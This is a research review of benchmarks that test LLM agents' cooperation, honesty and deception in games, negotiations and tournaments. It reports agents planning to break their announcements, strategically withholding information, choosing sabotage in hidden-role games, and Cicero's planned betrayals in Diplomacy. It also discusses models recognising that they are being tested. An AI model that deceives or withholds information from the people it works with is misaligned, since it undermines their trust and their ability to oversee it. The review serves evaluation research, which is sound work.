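For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more gradually replaced models that earned less. In the repeated public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.18 points in the equal mix and 1.49 in the final population, close to the 1.5 that full cooperation would give. No model learned anything during the simulation, so the improvement comes entirely from the change in partners. Comparing only its equal-mix score with full cooperation would make it look like a poor cooperator.

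An agent that cooperates under a good contract is taking the larger payoff, so its choice is little evidence that it would make a sacrifice. The contract score mostly measures whether at least one agent can write a good contract and whether the others will sign it. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing the best choice. Agreeing on such contracts is a useful ability and arguably a kind of cooperation, but it is different from sharing when that lowers the agent's own payoff.

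### What an average payoff can hide

The payments also make it hard to judge individual models by their earnings. Under contracts in the public goods game, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 points, more than full cooperation would give it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than it would get if everybody defected, though its result varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The group averaged 1.44, so the players contributed most of the time, and much of the difference in earnings probably came from payments between them.

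In the trust game, the average payoff over both players depends only on whether the first player invests. The two payoffs add up to 20 if it does, whether or not the partner shares, and to 8 if it doesn't. When the game was repeated, the average was 9.31 out of a possible 10, which implies that investors nearly always invested. The same investments would have produced the same average if every partner had kept all the money, so evaluators need to report the two roles separately.

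Tewolde and colleagues also ran the stag hunt, a game in which a player's best choice is to cooperate if the other player will. Without any mechanism, the agents averaged 3.67 points. When they could see new partners' past behavior, they averaged 4.96. This reputation mechanism recovered only 32% of the possible gain in the four dilemmas. This suggests that seeing a partner's record can help an agent that risks cooperating alone, but does less for an agent that gains by defecting against a cooperator.

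Agents with access to reputations cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. They may have seen a cooperative record as a chance to exploit the partner, or they may have handled the long histories badly. More information about the partner's own partners also lowered the average score from 32% to 23%, with the largest drop in the trust game. In theory, the fuller history should help, because a player needs it to distinguish a partner who cheated from one who was punishing a cheater.

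### Recall, recognition and rational defection

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so an LLM agent might recall the standard answer instead of reasoning about its situation. The *CoopEval* prompts give the actions neutral labels and don't name the games, but the payoffs still follow a familiar pattern. When the games were repeated, the agents recovered 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 36% in the less famous traveller's dilemma. Familiarity could explain the difference, but so could the number of choices, since agents choose between two actions in the prisoner's dilemma and among four prices in the traveller's dilemma.

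A more basic objection is that the prompt makes defection the correct choice. It gives each agent the objective of maximising its own total points, and in a single prisoner's dilemma against a stranger, defecting achieves this. An agent that cooperated in *CoopEval*'s one-off games would therefore not be following its instructions.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts similar games into realistic stories. GPT-5.1 wrote 1,535 scenarios about risks from AI, each with the payoff structure of one of six standard games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. The story describes all four outcomes in words, so the model being tested can see the payoffs but has to infer how much each side cares about them.

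The researchers had each of 15 models play both sides of every scenario. In the prisoner's dilemma stories, both sides cooperated 47% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with itself in 98% of the stories and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did so in 75% and 59%, although they nearly always defected in *CoopEval*'s one-off games.

Cobben and colleagues tested the effect of presentation more directly by adding numerical payoffs to the same stories. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which the worst outcome comes when neither side backs down, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points, and the share that matched self-interested equilibrium play rose by 7.7. When given only the payoffs, without the story, models chose the self-interested equilibrium in 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas.

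So the models' choices depend heavily on how a game is presented, even when the order of the payoffs stays the same. One possible explanation is that the numbers remind a model of textbook games. Another is that the story gives it more reasons to cooperate. For example, an arms race threatens civilians who aren't players in the game. If a model cares about them, it may prefer to limit the weapons whatever the rival does, in which case the situation isn't a prisoner's dilemma for that model.

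Claude Opus 4.5's 98% could therefore reflect concern about harm to outsiders more than willingness to cooperate with the other player. A story in which the players can cooperate only by harming outsiders, such as Green and Porter's cartel, would distinguish these explanations. A model that prioritizes the public should undercut the cartel's agreed price, while one that prioritizes its partners should keep to it.

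The effect of the numbers also differed a lot between models. Most of it came from the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, which lost 15 to 30 points each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast became more cooperative. A ranking of models in one format may therefore not hold in another.

Models might also behave well because they recognise a test. Cobben and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning of 10 models for signs of this, and it found them in 0.34% of the samples, with no model above 2%. A model may still recognise a test without writing that down.

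Even in games without a conflict, models can score well through a superficial habit. In the coordination scenarios, both sides want to choose the same option, and models succeeded 85% of the time when the payoffs were explicit. Shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 points on average. Two copies of a model that always choose the first option will coordinate perfectly as long as they see the same list.

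### Why open payoffs are still useful

Despite these objections, games with known payoffs let researchers make exact predictions and notice when agents violate them. If future rounds become more likely, for example, a selfish player has more to lose from a bad reputation and should cooperate more. Tewolde and colleagues found the reverse in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler reputation mechanism, where raising the probability of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the average payoff from 1.54 to 1.32. So the agents weren't just calculating the best response to the stated incentives, even though their written reasoning usually appealed to self-interest.

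Predictions also help explain why an intervention works. Cobben and colleagues added descriptions of five mechanisms to their stories, and the most successful was a mediator that privately recommends an action to each side. Across all six games, it raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points, from a baseline of 62%. Yet Tewolde and colleagues point out that such recommendations can't solve a social dilemma between selfish players, because anyone who ignores the advice still gains. Some of the improvement must come from games where the players only needed to coordinate. If the rate also rose in the prisoner's dilemma, models were following the mediator's advice against the interests of the side they represented.

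In Chicken, contracts and messages made the worst outcome, in which both models press ahead, more common. Its share of games rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. A model that had been told the other would back down often pressed ahead, which was the best response to that information, but the other model had been told the same thing. An evaluator who saw only the increase in bad outcomes might have concluded that the models had become hostile.

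*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that well-studied games are also useful because designers can choose payoffs that isolate a particular social skill, and researchers can compare models with a large body of results from people. The benchmark has 24 games in four levels. The first three cover single encounters, repeated encounters and group dilemmas, and the fourth adds private information and hidden roles.

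The experiment included 11 models from 2025 and 50 people. Every model had a lower behaviour score on the fourth level than on the first, but the size of the drop varied. GPT-5.1 fell from 93.0 to 86.2 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale from 91.3 to 78.2, while the human average fell from 86.3 to 80.7.

Hidden information may not fully explain these drops, because the games also change between levels. One game on the fourth level is Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Moving from an open prisoner's dilemma to Kuhn poker hides a card and also removes the common interest, so the lower score could be due to either change or both.

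Xie and colleagues also scored what the agents wrote and found a difference that the behaviour scores don't show. On the fourth level, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 94.0 for its reasoning and 58.0 for its messages to other players, while people scored 77.5 for reasoning and 84.7 for messages. A model can therefore analyse a situation with hidden information well and still communicate badly about it. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models under test, graded the reasoning, but the researchers report that their main conclusions held when they changed the judge.

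### Negotiating with secret score sheets

Negotiation tests can hide the payoffs without changing the rest of the task. In 2024, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues published a test in which six LLM agents negotiate a project with five open issues, such as where to build and who pays. Each agent has a secret score sheet listing the points each option is worth to it, and a minimum total it will accept. A deal needs the support of at least five agents, including the two that can veto it.

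To see the effect of the secrecy in a smaller example, suppose a company, a city and a union can choose among three deals, and each needs at least 50 points.

| Deal | Company | City | Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North site | 85 | 60 | 35 |
| East site | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| South site | 40 | 70 | 75 |

In the full table, only the east site is acceptable to everyone, but each agent in the negotiation sees only its own column. The company's agent can claim that the east site is worth too little, and the others can't tell whether it has reached its real minimum or is holding out for the north site. If they could see its column, they would know the claim was false.

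Abdelnabi and colleagues also gave agents different instructions. Cooperative agents look for a deal the group can accept, greedy agents try to maximise their own scores, and saboteurs try to spoil the negotiation. The score sheets stay the same, so a change in the result must come from the change in goals.

GPT-4 negotiated much better than earlier models, but even groups of cooperative GPT-4 agents often missed deals that all six parties would have accepted. A single greedy agent or saboteur made agreement less likely. These models are now several generations old, so the experiment's design is more useful today than its success rates.

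Because the designers know every score sheet, they can locate some failures exactly. An agent that proposes a deal below its minimum has probably misread its sheet, unless it is a saboteur. An agent that rejects a deal above its minimum may be holding out for more, which is bad for the group but may be what a greedy agent was told to do. The overall agreement rate does not distinguish between these two cases.

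It also counts honest and dishonest successes together. If the company's agent bluffs the union into supporting a deal it should have refused, the negotiation still ends in an agreement. An evaluator would have to check the final deal against every party's minimum to see that the union had lost out.

The roles change the agents' goals but keep their score sheets hidden from each other. A designer could measure the effect of hiding this information by running the same negotiation with all the score sheets open. If cooperative agents then reached many more deals, their earlier failures came from not knowing what the others needed. If greedy agents still failed, hidden information wasn't their main problem. The open and hidden versions would need the same total amount of text, because six score sheets are harder to read than one.

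### Learning without seeing others' rewards

Reinforcement-learning agents face a similar problem during training. Left to maximise their own rewards, they usually learn to defect in social dilemmas. Researchers can change this by giving each agent a social preference, an extra term in its reward that depends on how the others are doing. A benevolent agent, for example, maximises

uᵢ = rᵢ + α · (average of eⱼ over the other agents),

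where rᵢ is its own reward, eⱼ is a running total of agent j's recent rewards, and α is the weight it gives to others. To calculate this, an agent has to know everybody's rewards, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible elsewhere.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent still receives the others' observations and actions during training, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards. If it has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point, it credits another agent with 1 point for eating an apple.

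The method was tested in three games. In Escape Room, three of the five agents have to pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from Melting Pot, has five agents that pick apples. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if others remain nearby, so the group does better if everyone holds back. The agents can also fire a beam that makes the target lose 50 points.

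In Escape Room, selfish agents never learned to pull the lever and earned nothing. The best agents that could not see others' rewards reached the maximum of 17, as did agents that could.

In Clean Up, the most productive group that saw the true rewards collected 1,530 apples per episode. The most productive group that had to estimate the rewards collected about 12% fewer but divided the apples far more evenly. In the first group, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. In the second, every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples.

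Mohamed and colleagues also report Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that falls towards zero if any agent gets almost nothing. It was 70 for the group with more apples and 270 for the group with fewer. The group with more apples therefore ranks higher if the benchmark counts only apples, but lower if it also counts how they are shared. However, the two groups had different social preferences, so the hidden rewards aren't the only possible cause of the difference.

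The effect of hiding rewards is clearer when the agents being compared have the same preference. Inequity-averse agents dislike earning more or less than the others. In Clean Up, they produced more when they had to estimate the others' rewards than when they saw them, and the poorest agent earned more than twice as much. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards were misleading because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will soon have apples too. The agents that estimated rewards also estimated each other's future prospects, which corrected this impression. Agents that saw the true rewards and strongly disliked being ahead stopped eating altogether.

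The comparison changes that extra estimate as well as the visibility of the rewards, so the benefit may come from looking ahead rather than from hiding anything.

Hiding the rewards hurt performance more in Commons Harvest. The best agents that couldn't see the true rewards collected twice as much as selfish agents, but benevolent agents that could see them collected even more. The agents' predictions were also least accurate in this game, partly because the large penalty from the beam dominated what they learned. However, one agent got almost all the extra apples in the group that saw the true rewards.

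These results may make hidden rewards look easier to handle than they usually are. In the main experiments, every agent gets the same reward for the same event, so an agent that knows its own goals also knows everyone else's and can work out the rewards it isn't shown. But Ana's assistant can't work out Ben's preferences from Ana's, because they want different meeting times.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up. Each agent still judged the others by its own values, so it was wrong about some of them. For each social preference, these agents produced a similar total to agents that could see the true rewards, and divided it more evenly. But no group, even with the true rewards visible, gave more apples to the agents that valued them more, although each apple moved from a low-value to a high-value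 agent would have added a point to the total.

In another experiment, the researchers limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window. Benevolent agents that used their estimates to adjust how strongly they learned from each action kept up their production in Clean Up. Inequity-averse agents that added the estimates directly to their rewards stopped cooperating. Their reward estimates were as accurate as before, but their look-ahead, which estimated future prospects, went wrong because each window showed a different part of the map. Agents with true rewards also stopped cooperating when the same look-ahead was added. One component of the learning method was therefore responsible, but a benchmark that reported only the collapse would have made it seem that partial observability makes agents less cooperative.

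### Varying goals and information together

Researchers need to vary both goals and access to information in the same task to find out whether hidden information does more harm when goals conflict. The four versions of the meeting example at the start of the report do this, changing only the assistants' goals and what each assistant can see.

The interaction effect is the difference between two differences:

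(private goals, hidden − private goals, open) − (shared goal, hidden − shared goal, open),

where each term is the average score in that version. If hiding the calendars costs 10 points when the assistants share a goal and 25 when they don't, the interaction is −15 points. The first 10 points could come from forgetting to mention something or misreading a message. The additional 15 appear only when the assistants also have a reason to mislead each other or hold out.

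Some of the experiments above contain parts of this design. Tewolde and colleagues used the same format for the prisoner's dilemma, where interests conflict, and the stag hunt, where they mostly agree. In both games, they compared a short record of the partner's behaviour with a fuller one. The average payoff with the fuller record was 0.05 lower in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.07 lower in the stag hunt, and both differences are about the size of the variation between runs. These results show no sign that the effect of information depends on how much interests conflict, but the experiments varied information about past behaviour, while all the payoffs stayed visible.

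Mohamed and colleagues varied the agents' social preferences, their access to others' rewards and how much of the map they could see. But they retuned the learners for the partial view and trained them for longer, so comparing the full and partial views would mix the effects of information and training. They don't report an interaction between these factors. The training environment Coopetition-Gym has an option to hide how the agents' payoffs depend on one another, which could be used to vary the information in such an experiment.

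Even a perfectly designed experiment needs the correct maximum score for each version. In the uniform trading game, for instance, self-interested players can achieve at most 84% of the possible gain when both values are private. The maximum is 100% in the other three versions if teammates can talk freely. Ideal players would therefore produce an interaction of −16 percentage points.

| Version | Score, as a share of the possible gain | Ceiling | Score, as a share of the ceiling |
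| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared goal, values open | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Shared goal, values private | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Private goals, values open | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| Private goals, values private | 60% | 84% | 71% |

The interaction is about −4 points when scores are measured against the ceilings, compared with −15 points in the raw scores. The raw figure would therefore overstate the evidence that agents cooperate worse when they have both a motive and an opportunity to deceive. Most of the apparent failure would come from the trading game itself, so replacing the agents with better self-interested negotiators couldn't remove it.

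## Measuring lies and silence

An agent with private information can mislead the others, and a benchmark needs a rule for deciding when an agent has done so. Researchers have used very different rules, and the choice of rule can change which agents look most deceptive.

### Four ways to mislead

Suppose four scouts gather food and water for a shared settlement, and each sees only the region it is in. One scout is at a river with six units of water and learns that a drought will destroy most of the water in two rounds. The scout could mislead the others in four ways.

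| Kind | What the scout does | What an evaluator has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False statement | Reports that the river is dry | What the scout saw |
| Broken promise | Promises to deliver two units of water by round 5, then keeps them | What the scout did later |
| Misleading selection | Reports the water but leaves out the drought | Which facts mattered to the others |
| Silence | Sends no message | Why the scout said nothing |

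A log of the game is enough to identify false statements and broken promises, but not to show that they were deceptive. The scout may have misread its surroundings, or bandits may have taken the water it promised. To judge selective reporting and silence, the evaluator also has to decide what the scout should have mentioned, which depends on the scout's goal. A scout told to keep the settlement alive should mention the drought, but one told to collect more than anyone else may have no duty to do so.

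### Broken announcements

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured broken promises in six games with public payoffs. Five agents play ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, announces an action to the group, hears the other announcements and then acts. Breaking an announcement carries no direct penalty. The researchers count a broken announcement as planned if it differed from the agent's private plan.

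The table shows how often agents acted against their own announcements in groups of five copies of one model. The figures in parentheses are the share of those actions that were planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diner's dilemma (splitting a restaurant bill) | 96.7% (99.9%) | 98.4% (99.8%) | 26.7% (98.1%) |
| El Farol (a bar that is fun only if under half go) | 49.3% (32.3%) | 98.6% (100%) | 36.6% (73.8%) |
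| Volunteer's dilemma (one must pay or all lose) | 29.2% (4.5%) | 65.7% (87.0%) | 61.9% (44.4%) |
| Tragedy of the commons (overfishing a lake) | 74.2% (54.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) | 53.8% (89.2%) |
| Public goods (paying into a shared pool) | 25.5% (92.2%) | 87.6% (94.6%) | 19.8% (91.9%) |
| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets the reward) | 15.3% (75.8%) | 25.0% (75.2%) | 0% |

The paper's headline result is that over 90% of broken announcements were planned in the most deceptive conditions. This isn't the share of all announcements that were lies. In the public goods game, Claude planned 91.9% of its breaks but kept about 80% of its announcements. (The paper's introduction extends the headline figure to GPT-5.2 in El Farol, but the detailed results put it at 32.3% there.)

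No model was consistently honest. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the weakest-link game and broke most of them in the volunteer's dilemma. Llama would rank as the most honest of the three models in a benchmark that used only the fishing game, but last in one that used only the restaurant game. The number of rounds matters too. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the restaurant game and 6% in the second, so a one-round test would have made it look completely dishonest.

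The planned share depends partly on the prompt. Each agent must state what it will do and, separately, what it will announce, which may suggest that the two can differ. The agent sees its plan again when it chooses its action, which may make it more likely to follow through. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

GPT-5.2's behaviour in the volunteer's dilemma shows why the distinction is still worth making, since only 4.5% of its breaks were planned. Shi (2026), in *The Structure of Deception*, a master's thesis that covers the same experiments, suggests that these agents meant to volunteer but decided they weren't needed after hearing others volunteer. If so, they broke their word but weren't lying when they gave it.

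### Lies that help and honesty that doesn't

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a study of one-round games, classifies broken promises by how they affect both the agent and the group, because the rate of broken promises doesn't show whether they hurt the group. In its restaurant game, everyone earns 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke their announcements about equally often, but GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.00 points and Llama agents 2.99. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive meals, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which benefited the whole group.

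Mixed groups of GPT-5.2 and Claude agents show the reverse, becoming more honest and trusting without cooperating more. In the first round, they usually announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced expensive meals, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, but they still earned only 2.00 points each.

Llama did badly in mixed groups. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other models treat them as nonbinding. However, agents in the all-Llama groups ordered cheap meals even after the others announced expensive ones, so Llama doesn't simply match its order to the announcements.

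### When agents can say nothing

In these games, an agent has to announce something, so it can't hide its plan without lying. Shi, Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*. Four GPT-5.4 agents, set to low reasoning effort, play a settlement game like the one above for ten rounds. The settlement uses one unit of food and one of water per round, and everyone loses if either runs out. Before acting in each round, an agent can send one public and one private message, or none.

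Aligned agents have the goal "Ensure settlement survival." Competitive agents have to end with more resources than anyone else. Mixed teams have two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that has to visit every region. Each kind of team played 50 games.

The table gives three ways of counting deception. An agent-round is one agent's turn in one round. The last column adds up the agent-rounds that Shi's thesis classifies as planned or unplanned deception, including planned silence.

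| Team | Share of messages labelled deceptive | Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | All messages per 100 agent-rounds | Agent-rounds with deception, including silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | 28.65% | 23.25 | 86 | 24.85% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 14.20 | 74 | 22.35% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 7.95 | 41 | 30.80% |

Aligned agents look the most deceptive per message and per agent-round, but competitive agents do once planned silence counts. (The percentages in the first column leave out messages that the researchers couldn't verify.)

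Competitive agents sent fewer than half as many messages as aligned ones, which explains most of the difference in the second column. If they had sent as many messages as aligned agents and kept their own rate of deception per message, they would have sent about 17 deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds instead of 8. The message count doesn't directly explain the difference in the first column, which already adjusts for it, though competitive agents may have spoken mainly when they had something harmless to say.

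Shi calls this second measure deception per opportunity. It counts a silent round as an opportunity to deceive that the agent didn't take, so an agent can lower its score by withholding everything it knows.

### What the labels count

With 50 games per team, the seven-point gap per message is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from the labelling. Fixed rules compare each report with what the sender has observed. If an agent reports on a region it has never visited, the rules label the message a fabrication even if it is true. For example, if one scout finds five units of gold in the mines and tells a second scout, who passes the news on, the second scout's message counts as deceptive.

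Shi chose this rule to measure whether agents claim more than they have seen for themselves. But a helpful teammate passes on news, and aligned agents receive roughly twice as many messages that they could pass on.

Another rule labels a report false if it contains "found" or "discovered" and the agent hasn't observed a discovery event. Taken literally, this would penalise a scout who arrives at a river that has had four units of water since the start and truthfully reports having "found" them.

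The rules are much more lenient about misleading selection, counting an omission only when an agent claims that nothing notable happened. A scout that reports some food but leaves out an approaching drought counts as truthful. Competitive agents have more to gain from such reports, so the labels may overstate deception by aligned agents and understate it by competitive ones. Shi expects that comparing claims with the true state of the world would give lower fabrication rates. Making this comparison separately for each kind of team would show how much of the gap remains.

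Labelling probably doesn't explain all the fabrications. They rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last, although agents had visited more regions by then and should have broken the rule about unvisited regions less often. Shi suggests that agents may be filling gaps in their knowledge with plausible claims. The aligned agents' plans usually showed no intention to deceive, which fits this explanation. Such agents are unreliable teammates, but it may be wrong to call their fabrications "deception".

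The aligned teams also didn't have a purely shared goal. The instructions told every agent that the agents would be ranked by personal gold if the settlement survived, so an aligned agent had some reason to keep a gold discovery to itself.

### Planned silence

Competitive agents planned deception in 24.65% of agent-rounds, compared with 4.75% for aligned agents. In most rounds with planned deception, the agent planned to withhold something and sent no deceptive message (61% in aligned teams, 85% in mixed teams and 93% in competitive teams). A benchmark that checks only agents' messages would miss these cases.

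To judge whether the deception was planned, a second copy of GPT-5.4 compared each agent's private plan with the labels on its messages. Shi reports that this judge reduced false positives to below 5%, from about 94% with a keyword search. Checking the judge against human labels helps validate its reading of the plans, but not the rules that label the messages. The judge also didn't see what the agent had observed, so it couldn't tell whether a silent agent had anything useful to report.

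According to the study's abstract, the prompts make no reference to deception or strategy. But the planning prompt contains instructions to consider "what's in your interest to share or keep private" and to write down a strategy, including what the agent won't share. Some plans to withhold information may simply be responses to these instructions. Aligned agents received the same prompt and planned deception far less often, so the agents' goals do seem to matter. Testing a version that requested only the agent's next action would show how much of the planned withholding comes from the prompt.

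The competitive scouts, unlike the agents in Yadav and colleagues' office, had been told to pursue their own totals, so even intentional silence isn't necessarily a failure to cooperate. Their settlements survived in 47 of 50 games, and the aligned teams' settlements survived in all 50, so the survival rate gives little indication of how much the scouts withheld.

### Games that reward deception

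In some benchmarks, deception is part of playing well. *LieCraft* is a hidden-role game like Werewolf, except that its five players secretly choose their roles, either helping with a mission or sabotaging it. Saboteurs earn a bonus if they do enough damage and the others don't identify them. The game can be presented in ten themes with the same rules, including a fantasy quest, a hospital allocating resources and an insurer handling claims.

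*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often four of them chose to cooperate and gives each a skill rating based on finishing order.

| Model | Cooperated, average | Lowest theme | Highest theme | Skill rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 74% | 100% | 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 57% | 99% | 29.4 |
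| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 12% | 100% | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 13% | 29% | 21.8 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models were willing to act unethically. But a model that chose sabotage may just have been trying to win, because the designers set the points so that a lone saboteur could expect to earn 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator, as compensation for the risk. One theme also reverses the ethics, because cooperators carry out a crime and defectors side with undercover police, but the average still counts defecting there as uncooperative.

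The wide variation between themes is more revealing. Gemma 3 27B always cooperated in the insurance theme but only 12% of the time in the policing theme, although the underlying game was the same. A benchmark with a single theme could have ranked it near the top or the bottom.

*LieCraft* also shows that a model's skill at deception can differ from its willingness to deceive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely chose sabotage but was the best at it, winning nearly half the games in which it did. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose sabotage most of the time but was less effective at it. The estimate of Claude's skill is uncertain, though, because about nine in ten of its sabotage choices were in games with fantasy or criminal themes.

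When models deceived others successfully, they mostly steered the discussion or shifted blame. A GPT-4o judge, which agreed closely with people on 100 test cases, classified no more than 9% of any model's successful deceptive speech as direct falsehoods. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by their crewmates. Those agents also preferred ambiguity to outright lies, and deceiving others rarely improved their win rates.

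Winning is a poor measure of deception. Mirakhor (2026) compared win-based ratings with agents' stated beliefs in more than 8,700 games of Among Us. The ratings reflected how well crewmates detected impostors but did not reflect the impostors' deception at all.

### Bluffing with face-down cards

Bluffing is also little evidence of dishonesty when the rules clearly allow it. In *Cattle Trade*, four players collect sets of animal cards through auctions and private trades. A player who wants an opponent's animal offers money cards face down. Some money cards are worth nothing, so an offer of three cards could be worth 150 coins or zero. The opponent can accept without looking or make a counteroffer, and any positive counteroffer beats an offer of zero. The agents can't chat, so a bluffer makes no false statement, and everyone knows that an offer may be worthless.

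Müller and Müller (2026), in *Cattle Trade*, tested seven inexpensive models and three scripted players in 242 games. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, bluffed by offering only worthless cards in 8.8% of its trades, while the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did so in 25.7%. However, the script that came second overall bluffed in 27% of its trades, so more honest players did not always do better.

A bluff's timing and target matter more than how often a player bluffs. Gemini 3 Flash used worthless offers against opponents who had no money to counter with. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite sometimes started trades after it had run out of money, so some of its "bluffs" were probably mistakes, but the bluff rate counts them too. Success also depends on the opponent. A bluff was very unlikely to work against the second-placed script, which never accepted an offer unseen.

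The overall score in *Cattle Trade* covers much more than bluffing. The best players spent their money efficiently and bid more aggressively late in the game. A high rank is evidence of skill in a competitive economy, but a developer can't infer from it whether the model would mislead a customer.

### Skill and disposition

Researchers can measure a model's skill at deception by telling it to deceive and seeing whether it succeeds, but to measure its disposition they have to leave the choice open. Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, did both with four now-superseded models. When told to deceive, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded almost every time. Without that instruction, all four models still chose deception over confession every time in one of the two games. Because they all behaved the same way, this result can't show which model is more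 inclined to deceive, and it may reflect the game's incentives as much as the models.

In the bidding tasks of *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents often made deceptive claims even when the prompt didn't mention deception. Explicitly permitting deception raised the density of GPT-5's deceptive claims from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't improve agents' win rates. A benchmark that permits deception may therefore overstate how much a model ordinarily deceives.

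Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests can also affect skill and disposition differently. After Olson and colleagues removed it from open models, the Gemma and DeepSeek versions chose sabotage much more often, but the modified models were worse at achieving their goals.

*Cattle Trade* could be adapted to test disposition by adding a chat channel and letting players promise not to make worthless offers. An agent that then offered three zero-value cards would be breaking its promise, whereas under the ordinary rules it would only be bluffing. Testers could compare the two versions to see whether a promise changes how the agent plays.

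## Tournaments and field trials

When researchers build every player in an experiment, an agent meets only behaviour the researchers thought of. In a tournament, rival teams build the other players, and in a field trial, agents act for people whose wishes the researchers didn't write. The results are harder to interpret because nobody holds the other agents fixed, but agents in ordinary use face the same uncertainty about how others will behave.

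### Cicero's record in Diplomacy

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planning algorithm to play Diplomacy. In 40 anonymous online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Diplomacy players need allies, so the result looked like evidence that an AI system could cooperate with strangers.

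*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) evaluated Cicero's tactics separately from its conversation, using about two dozen more games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed them but struggled to persuade or deceive them, so its wins seem to have come mainly from better moves.

Cicero's honesty was also in doubt. Meta had designed it to be largely honest by basing its messages on the moves it planned to make, but in *AI Deception* (2024), Peter Park and colleagues found planned betrayals in its games. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England there. Because the agreement came first, the betrayal wasn't just a later change of plan.

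### The MindGames competition

*MINDGAMES* reports on a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI research conference. Across two stages, 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games. Teams could revise their agents during the first stage, but the organisers froze the agents and reset their ratings for the second. One division allowed only open models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the other allowed any model.

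The organisers chose four games:

- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields, round after round. The player with more troops on a battlefield wins it.
- In a three-player version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players chat and then choose separately whether to cooperate with each of the other two.
- In Codenames, two teams of two compete to find their own words on a board of 25. One member of each team, the spymaster, knows which words are theirs and gives one-word clues to the other.
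- In Secret Mafia, two of the six players secretly work together to eliminate the rest.

The competition rated agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. An agent's rating rises when it wins, and rises more if the win was unexpected. The rating therefore measures how often an agent beats the others in the pool, not how much they achieve together.

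This matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. At the end of a game, the player or players with the highest total receive +1 and everyone else receives −1. If all three always cooperate, they tie and each receives +1, but the same happens if all three always defect.

Cooperation can still raise a player's score, but mainly when players ally against another player. Suppose each pair of players earns the payoffs from *CoopEval*: 2 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a defector against a cooperator, who gets 0. Two players who cooperate with each other and defect against the third each earn at least 3 points per round, while the third earns at most 2. A high rating in this game may reflect skill at forming alliances, but it isn't evidence that the group did well. One team, RLGaming, reported that its trained agents ended up always defecting.

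The agent that ranked first in both divisions across Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames used a model with only 8 billion parameters, which its team had trained on the games. It finished ahead of an agent that used OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without such training. This suggests the ranking depends a good deal on preparation for these particular games.

### Invalid moves and the rankings

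The competition's organisers also checked how often agents broke the rules. The table covers the second stage.

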